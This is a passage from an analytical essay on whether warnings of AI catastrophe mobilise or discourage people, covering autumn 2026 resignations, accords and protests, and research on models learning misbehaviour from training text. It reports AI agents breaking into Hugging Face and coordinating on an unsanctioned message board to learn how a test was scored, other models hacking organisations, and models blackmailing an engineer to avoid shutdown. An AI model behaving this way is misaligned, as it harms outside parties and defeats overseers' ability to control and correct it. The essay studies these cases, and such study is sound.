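A small loss of effort can be decisive when the outcome is close. In 2016, Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2% and Wisconsin by 0.8%, so Westwood and colleagues think a drop of a few per cent in her supporters' turnout could have been important. Nobody knows whether the outcome for AI is similarly close, and if it isn't, even a large fall in effort may change nothing.

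It also matters who gives up. Suppose that a declaration reaches a million ordinary people and a thousand specialists, and that each specialist contributes as much to preventing catastrophe as 2,000 ordinary people. If the public does 1% more as a result and the specialists do 2% less, the public's extra effort is worth 10,000 people's contributions, and the specialists' lost effort is worth 40,000. Overall effort falls, although an opinion poll would show that the declaration had mobilized people. (Again, the figures are invented.)

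These weights depend on what would prevent a catastrophe. If prevention requires a technical breakthrough, losing a few discouraged researchers could be serious. If it requires an international treaty, public pressure may matter more than another paper on alignment. A researcher's departure also matters less if someone equally good takes over the post.

All the experiments above studied students or the general public. The evidence about people who work on AI safety is mostly anecdotal and conflicting. Yudkowsky said in a 2022 post that he was trying a little less hard, while one reader took up alignment research because of that post. Specialists know more than the public, so a speech may do less to change their minds. But many were already worried, so they have more hope to lose.

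### What a decisive experiment would compare

A better experiment would have to separate hopelessness from fear. Researchers could assign people at random to one of four texts of equal length, three of them by the same speaker:

| Text | How it describes the danger | What it says people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | Doesn't mention it | Nothing about AI |
| Warning | AI catastrophe is very likely on the present course | Safety research or an international halt could still prevent it |
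| One approach ruled out | The same | Safety research will fail, but a halt could prevent it |
| Declaration of unstoppability | AI catastrophe is certain | Nothing can prevent it |

The most important comparison is between the warning and the declaration. Both are frightening, so a difference in effort would mainly reflect whether people thought they could still do something. Comparing the declaration only with the unrelated text would mix the effects of fear and hopelessness, and fear might raise effort enough to hide the drop that hopelessness causes. The text that rules out one approach would show whether people switch to the other.

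The researchers would need to measure belief in the declaration separately from efficacy beliefs, and then test whether participants would give up money and time. They might give each person $20 and an hour, and let them either keep the money and leave or contribute to safety research, a campaign for a halt, or an unrelated charity. The unrelated charity would be a control, like the food charity Cutler and colleagues used, because people who felt generally listless would give less to every cause. A second measurement some months later would show whether the effect lasted.

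If the effects are as small as those in the Covid-19 experiment, the study would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups requires about 1,600 people in each. That is feasible for the general public but not for AI safety researchers, who are far fewer. With 200 researchers in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.28 standard deviations, so it might miss a loss of effort large enough to matter.

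It would also be hard to justify telling hundreds of safety researchers that their work is hopeless to see whether they stop. A more acceptable study might follow research teams before and after a respected colleague publicly declares that it is too late, and compare them with similar teams without such a colleague. But the colleague's reasons for despair, such as a failed project or a reckless employer, might discourage the rest of the team even if the colleague said nothing.

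## Do warnings provoke the resistance that proves them false?

A statement that discourages safety researchers might still make people outside the laboratories angry enough to act. According to the countermobilization argument, predictions of AI catastrophe can prevent the catastrophe in this way:

1. People hear the prediction and start to take the danger seriously.
2. They protest, donate, lobby or vote because of it.
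3. Companies and governments respond by making AI safer or slowing its development.
4. The probability of catastrophe falls far enough that it never happens, and the prediction turns out to be false.

A real episode has to pass three tests before anyone can cite it as a declaration of unstoppability that defeated itself:

- Content: the speaker said that catastrophe was unstoppable, not just likely.
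- Cause: people responded because of the statement, and would otherwise have done less.
- Effect: their response lowers the probability of catastrophe.

An episode that passes only the tests of cause and effect is evidence that warnings work, but people might react very differently to being told that nothing could help.

The autumn of 2026 is a good episode to examine because a warning about extinction reached an enormous audience, and companies and governments made several promises in the following weeks.

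### From Coxon's resignation to the December deadlines

The main events were:

- 8 September: Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Forlini put the number of views at more than 150 million within two days.
- 9 September: Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him and put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.
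- 12 September: Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and his main rivals endorsed the idea within hours.
- 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.
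- 9 November: Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
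- 23 November: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call commits nobody to anything.
- 3 December: The companies that had signed the White House accord agreed on dates. By 31 December each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

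### Did anyone say that catastrophe was unstoppable?

Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is a claim about what might happen. In Stanciuc's account, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. These complaints make sense only if somebody could act differently.

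The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other employees to rethink their work. In an interview for ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), he welcomed Amodei's essay as a substantial step towards "some sort of slowdown".

The other speakers left room for action too. Hubinger's estimate allows for an almost 90% chance of survival over the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged countries that week to put guarantees in place "before it is too late", so he evidently thought there was still time. Amodei called for a slower pace and Bengio for treaties.

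Two much older predictions come closer to declaring AI unstoppable. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, recalls that in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to eventually control humanity. Within ten years another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. But both men meant machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

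The autumn's warnings therefore fail the content test, although some people may have heard them as hopeless. Forlini complained that Coxon's post left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Someone who accepted Coxon's account of why researchers carry on, and concluded that nobody would ever stop, could have taken him to mean that everyone was doomed. Finding out how many people understood him that way would require a survey.

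Among the reaction functions described earlier, curve A (alarm always mobilizes people) and curve C (people eventually give up) differ only when the announced probability is above about 75%. None of these speakers announced a figure that high. Even a very strong response to a warning of 10% would fit both curves, so we couldn't infer from it whether people would have fought or given up if Coxon had told them that they were certain to die.

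### What people did afterwards

Some politicians responded so quickly that Coxon's post must at least have prompted them to speak when they did. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

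Polls from the following weeks found widespread concern about AI among Americans. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and reached the conclusion in its title. It also covers a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

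But many Americans were worried long before September. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 70% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites that poll and reports that the median risk estimate among 89 people rose from 50% to 70% after they heard Soares speak at Harvard, but these people had chosen to attend a talk about the danger. The 2023 and 2026 questions were different, so the difference between their percentages would not measure how far opinion had moved.

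A poll that repeats the same question would be more useful. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes a chart from Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned firm, based on about 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The journalist Joe Weisenthal said the results showed "a year's worth of changing attitudes about AI in one week".

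There are two reasons for caution. Franzen dates the chart to 9 September, a day after Coxon resigned and three days before Amodei's essay, so some of the change may have come before the warnings. Also, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticised Blue Rose in March for asking leading questions about AI.

Telling a pollster that you are worried takes almost no effort, and fewer people gave up time or money. In mid-September, campaigners protested outside Downing Street for tougher controls, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) connected the protest with Hubinger's estimate. On 20 October an American nonprofit, Irreplaceable, held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. Its appeal for supporters, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes Hubinger at the top of a section called "In their own words".

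The walkout was widespread but apparently small. Activists rallied in 50 American cities and campuses, but only about two dozen came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at one state college. If those turnouts were typical, perhaps one to three thousand people took part nationwide.

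Another campaign, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, asks people to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. Online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers are leading it. Signing takes less commitment than leaving work to protest, but the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

Political donations moved against the AI industry as well. Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation, is a super PAC, an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It started with more than $100 million, but Hashim and Irwin (2026) found, in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, that it reported no new donations from July through September. By October, funds that support AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. However, Coxon resigned three-quarters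 of the way through the July to September quarter, so his post can't explain why donors gave nothing in July and August.

Money had not reached everyone who wanted to resist. On 25 November, in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) described grassroots groups as very underfunded and said that too few people were acting on the short time left to slow AI down. The complaint should be discounted a little because Gates had founded one of these groups and was appealing for support. But Gates probably would not have published the appeal if many volunteers and donations had arrived since September.

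### The July break-in and other rival causes

The actions of AI systems over the summer may explain much of the response. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored.

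Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta described a comparable case in early August, Veiga reports. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Even so, people no longer needed a forecast to believe that AI agents could break into other organisations' systems.

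The break-in could have caused both the warnings and the response. If it frightened researchers into speaking out and officials into seeking an agreement, the agreement would follow the warnings even if no official had read them. ABC News quoted Coxon as saying that conversations about the technology's big risks had come up more and more often inside the companies in recent months. That fits this possibility, though he did not say the break-in was the reason.

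Several responses can be traced at least partly to the break-in. A letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees asking for tools to pace development appeared in July, after the break-in and weeks before Coxon resigned. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The White House accord also addresses this kind of danger. Its controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Officials could have written that with only the Hugging Face attack in mind.

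The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) likewise argued that recorded incidents warranted tighter oversight, not panic. They thought governments could have justified audits without accepting anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

The timing somewhat supports the opposite view. The leading companies' chief executives did not jointly endorse a slowdown until about seven weeks after the break-in, four days after Coxon's post. But governments often take months to react, and the midterm elections on 3 November gave American politicians another reason to do something about an unpopular industry in September.

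That unpopularity had little to do with fears of extinction. Lichtenberg cites three organisations that tracked opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. All three found that opposition first became a majority in February and March 2026. Residents blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, among other things. In the first quarter of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

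Lichtenberg's best evidence is a comparison with earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Both were safety researchers with a message much like Coxon's, so the message alone can't explain why Coxon's post drew more than 20 times as many views as Leike's. ABC News reported that Coxon himself had not expected a big response and thought the moment was "ripe".

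Chance may also have helped. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. It can also start with something as trivial as which popular account shares a post first.

Campaigners had been organising for months as well. Trade unions, Christian groups and AI safety organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. Ekō's petition supporting it, *The Human Statement*, has gathered 340,000 signatures, though some may have come after Coxon resigned. Irreplaceable had launched in August, and its organisers already had a cause, a staff and a list of allies when Hubinger gave them a striking quotation.

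The warnings may still have had an effect, because a warning and an incident can each make the other more persuasive. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a White House accord by the end of September was 5% with neither the break-in nor the warnings, 10% with only the warnings, 25% with only the break-in, and 60% with both. The warnings then raised the chance by 35 percentage points, but would have raised it by only 5 without the break-in. In that case, neither the warnings nor the break-in would deserve all the credit.

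The warnings pass the cause test for the politicians' first statements and probably for part of the public attention. They may also have made the October walkout larger. For the accord, the Paris Call and the UN appeal, the evidence is too weak to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the summer's incidents.

### Resistance to the warnings themselves

The warnings also led people to resist the speakers. On 13 September, Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted some regulation. David Sacks called the legislation that Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an established company would use the rules to protect itself from competitors. Expensive safety requirements can have that effect, since a rich company can afford them more easily than a new one. But they may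 also be necessary, so legislators would have to judge each one separately.

From the left, Lennard (2026) argues instead, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that talk of existential risk gives executives a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harm their products already do. She finds it suspicious that they called for a slowdown just as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. If she is right, the warnings redirected existing resistance instead of creating more.

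The October walkout is some evidence that this redirection was incomplete. KQED photographed protesters who wanted to freeze AI development carrying signs that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and the walkout's partners included a nurses' union and environmental groups. The protesters opposed both present and future harms. Lennard has a stronger case about the companies and the White House, since audits and board committees will do little for someone who lives next to a data centre and can't afford the electricity bill.

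Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. Customers may conclude that a technology powerful enough to destroy civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as email. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his shares in Anthropic vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a good answer to doubts about his motives, but Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it.

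Investors' behaviour offers mixed evidence of such an effect. Lennard notes that AI shares fell in the days after the warnings, which would be unusual if they had worked as advertising. Two months later, however, Anthropic sold a record amount of stock. Serazio also recalls the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and others demanded an immediate moratorium on more powerful AI systems. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. This doesn't prove that alarm attracted the money, but it does show that the letter didn't stop people from investing.

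Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and assumed that the people who build the technology know best. This is partly fair, because Hubinger was giving a personal estimate and many people repeated it as if it were a measurement. The International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts, describes the likelihood of losing control as "unusually ambiguous". That is a reason to distrust both precise figures and anyone who is sure that there is no danger.

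Ball also criticises the story that technical progress is practically a law of nature. Of the industry's claims, this one seems the most likely to discourage resistance, because people don't campaign against what they think they can't change. Coxon's demand for a slowdown contradicts it, so a critic could reject his account of the danger and still agree with him that people can choose how fast to build AI.

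### Will the promises lower the risk?

A promise lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it leads a company to reduce that risk in ways it otherwise wouldn't have. Some of the accord's requirements may change very little. Anthropic, for instance, already had a team working on alignment, so a promise to form a safety team will not change the company much.

An outside auditor could matter more. An auditor watching the agents' communications in July, for example, might have found the message board before hundreds of agents joined the attack. But an auditor would need access to such records, and the company would have to act on the findings even when that delayed a product. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering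 giving the framework legal force, which would make it harder for a company to ignore an unwelcome report.

The dates are also a problem if Amodei is right about how little time there is. The period in which he feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet runs from about March to September 2027. The accord's first deadlines fall before then. The UN's year ends in late November 2027, after that period, and countries would still have to put a framework into practice.

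The promises could even increase the risk by reassuring people too soon. A senator who wanted to avoid a difficult vote could point to the accord and say that the companies were already dealing with the problem. If a stronger law failed as a result, the warnings would have provoked a response that left people less safe. But a company that has publicly promised an audit gives campaigners something definite to demand, and a broken promise might persuade Congress that voluntary measures don't work.

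The effect test can't be judged yet. By February 2027 it should be clear whether the six companies hired auditors, adopted standards and convened their board committees. It would be better evidence if an auditor found a dangerous fault and a company delayed or withdrew a model because of it, since that would show that the accord had changed a decision. Even then, nobody could say how much the probability of extinction had fallen. If 2027 passed without a catastrophe, people would argue about the precautions as they still argue about the Year 2000 repairs.

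For now, the events of autumn 2026 support a limited version of the countermobilization argument. Warnings that left room for action helped provoke some resistance, at a time when AI systems had just misbehaved and the public was already hostile to the industry. Hardly anyone had declared catastrophe unstoppable, so these events provide almost no evidence about how people respond to that claim.

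## When AI systems learn from predictions of their own misbehaviour

A prediction of AI catastrophe could help cause the catastrophe even if it discourages no one. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of public text, including predictions that AI will deceive people and escape their control. A model might learn from those predictions to behave the same way.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web pages, books and articles. To do this well, it has to learn how doctors, pirates, detectives and AIs tend to behave. Its developer later instructs it to act as an AI assistant. If the AIs in its training text usually lie to prevent a shutdown, the model may predict that an assistant facing shutdown would lie. Because a model acts by producing the words it predicts, it would then lie itself.

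Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, described this danger in a March 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. A commenter suggested training a small model on "doom-y" documents, such as Yudkowsky's writing, to see whether it became more misaligned. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that mixing such text into pretraining data would be more interesting. Turner told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

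### The pretraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most material about AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% extra documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Language models wrote these documents in styles such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

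The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 involved new situations, to test whether the effects would spread.

The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. It includes two more models that received the bad-AI documents only late in pretraining. The last column gives the rates after the researchers trained the models on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, much as companies do before releasing a model.

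| Text about AI | Matched questions | New questions | Matched questions, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad-AI documents in the second stage only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Bad-AI documents in a short extra stage at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

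A model that answered at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% may reflect only a weaker preference for good behaviour. The models that received the bad-AI documents late are better evidence of harm, because random answering can't explain rates of 67% or 74%.

But public predictions about AI are scattered through the web text that models learn from first. The model that received documents about AI behaving badly throughout is therefore the closest match, and after later training it behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, but they have no clear explanation. They also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences may be chance.

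The effect of filtering also shrank to 4 percentage points after later training, although it was 10 points when the researchers told the models "You are an AI assistant." The filtering comparison best represents the harm that existing text does, because it removes real text instead of adding artificial documents.

Some results in *Alignment Pretraining* changed between versions. In their December 2025 announcement, the researchers reported that harmless extra training on coding and multiple-choice questions largely undid the benefits of later training in the ordinary and bad-AI models. In the revised paper, the same kind of extra training left all the models about as well behaved as before.

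Independent replications are scarce. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned data in a small artificial world. On harder tasks, pretraining on such data seemed to help bad behaviour spread to other areas after a model was trained to misbehave in one. The same experiment with natural language would, according to the paper, take far more computing power than is feasible for a single study. Repeating the main experiment at its original size would be cheaper, since Tice and colleagues put the cost at about $35,000 per model.

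### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic has attributed misbehaviour in its own models partly to pretraining. In a test with a fictional scenario, models learned that an engineer planning to shut them down was having an affair, and many threatened to expose him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time, but no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

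In the technical version, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI character to do. They say it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the company's training had tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude.

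They also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. This shows that text about good AIs can improve behaviour, but not that text about bad AIs caused the problem. To show that it did, someone would have to remove the science fiction from pretraining and see whether the blackmail stopped.

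Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming the whole internet for Claude's behaviour. The company has an interest in that explanation, but it also blamed its own safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had not prepared the model to act on its own with software tools.

Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour by training a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. Even if science fiction did cause the blackmail, a modest amount of later safety training could largely remove it, at least in these tests.

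### How easily later training overrides text

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such text has fragile effects. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, and then on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples (2%) instead favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

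This result suggests that a small amount of later training might override gloomy predictions too, but also that a few badly chosen rewards could cancel the benefits of stories about good AIs. The experiment concerned an invented shipping rule, so it is only indirect evidence about text that depicts AI as hostile.

Researchers disagree about how long such effects last. Baines and colleagues cite a March 2026 study from OpenAI, led by Tomek Korbak, in which the effects tended to disappear when models learned to reason at length. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements in their models survived reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But they used only tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so they did not test whether the improvements would survive rewards for harmful behaviour.

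### Whether the model believes anything

In Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, whoever believes the prediction also acts on it. When a model learns from predictions that AI will escape control, the writer who believes them doesn't train the model, the engineers who train it needn't believe them, and the model, which acts, may not believe anything. It might produce a blackmail threat because the threat fits the character, much as a novelist can predict what a murderer would do next without approving of murder.

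A model's reports about itself don't settle whether it has acquired a belief from the text. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked a model what it thought than when they asked it what Claude thought. In the shipping experiment, the model that had switched to the cheapest crews endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. If a belief is any internal state that guides behaviour, the model may have acquired one, though not necessarily the one it reports. Nobody knows whether a model can have beliefs in the narrower sense that requires conscious conviction.

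The rest of the definition is easier to meet. Tice and colleagues changed only the training text, and the models' choices changed, so different text would have led to different behaviour. Biggs also requires that people mistake the cause, which they could do by taking a model's blackmail as independent proof that the warnings had been right. But choosing a bad answer on a test is very different from taking control of the world. For a prediction of catastrophe to fulfil itself this way, the misbehaviour would have to survive later training in a much more capable model, and people would have to fail to stop it.

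### Hostile AI and lost control

None of these experiments tested declarations that catastrophe is unstoppable. A story in which an AI copies itself to another computer and lies about it shows a model what an AI might do, whereas a declaration that governments will never act in time may describe only people. A model trained on such a declaration could learn that AIs escape, that human instructions no longer matter, or nothing about how an assistant should behave.

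The filter that Tice and colleagues used can't separate these possibilities. It removed documents that mentioned HAL 9000, MIRI, OpenAI or large language models, and documents that combined words such as "robot" and "dangerous". One document it removed was a report on a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University about the ethical use of AI by the military. The bad-AI documents the researchers added described AIs choosing harmful actions, not people losing hope of controlling them.

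A direct test would add equal amounts of three kinds of text to the training data of otherwise identical models: stories about hostile AIs, forecasts that people could still prevent a catastrophe, and declarations that nobody can. If only the stories made models behave worse, declarations would do no harm through training data. If the declarations made behaviour worse than the forecasts did, the hopelessness itself would be contributing. Researchers would also have to repeat the test after later training, since much of the effect might disappear.

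*Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* quotes Amodei calling the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He was advising people on how to discuss AI risk, so his remark is not evidence about what models learn from training text.

It is also unclear whether fiction affects models more than forecasts do. Anthropic suspects fiction about AI, which has accumulated for decades, more than any other source. But when Tice and colleagues used fiction to improve models, including versions of classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, it worked much less well than documents that described an AI's choices directly. They suggest that too much of the text was plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply the lessons elsewhere. If the same is true of bad examples, a detailed forecast of how an AI would deceive its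 developers could have more effect per word than a novel.

### Filtering, adding and writing less

AI companies could filter gloomy text out of their training data. The *Alignment Pretraining* announcement said the team didn't expect to recommend this, because models would understand AI risk less well and so be worse at helping with safety research and at advising policymakers and the public. A commenter added that a model that knew nothing about cheating on its training tasks would probably cheat less often at first, but might learn worse lessons from cheating when it eventually did.

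Models can also infer things that no filter would catch. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who studies how models generalise, described a model trained on harmless facts about somebody's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The model inferred that the tastes were Adolf Hitler's and began to identify as him.

Adding text about well-behaved AIs seems more promising, because it reduced bad choices far more than filtering did. Once Tice and colleagues had added this text, filtering as well brought little or no further benefit after later training. The added text also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. When the researchers trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all of them began to misbehave more broadly, including the one that had received the added text.

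A more basic objection is that the greatest danger may not come from imitation. One commenter on the announcement argued that more power helps any capable agent achieve its goals, whatever it has read. If so, better training text might remove the early warning signs but leave the danger. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored, behaviour that looks more like a product of training rewards than of science fiction.

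People who write about AI risk could also write less, or try to keep their work out of training data. A commenter on Turner's essay thought writers had a responsibility to block the programs that collect text for AI companies, though no method is foolproof. Another doubted self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens. The smallest amount of bad-AI text in the main experiments of Tice and colleagues was 500 million tokens, the length of nearly 400,000 essays of 1,000 words. Less might be enough, since the models' behaviour settled early in the second stage of training, but a single essay is very unlikely to matter.

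Silence would also deprive people of warnings they could act on. One commenter expected some people to use Turner's idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who speculates about dangerous AI. A company that fears such speculation will affect its models can change how it trains them without asking anyone to stop writing. If it doesn't, it is much more responsible than the writers are.
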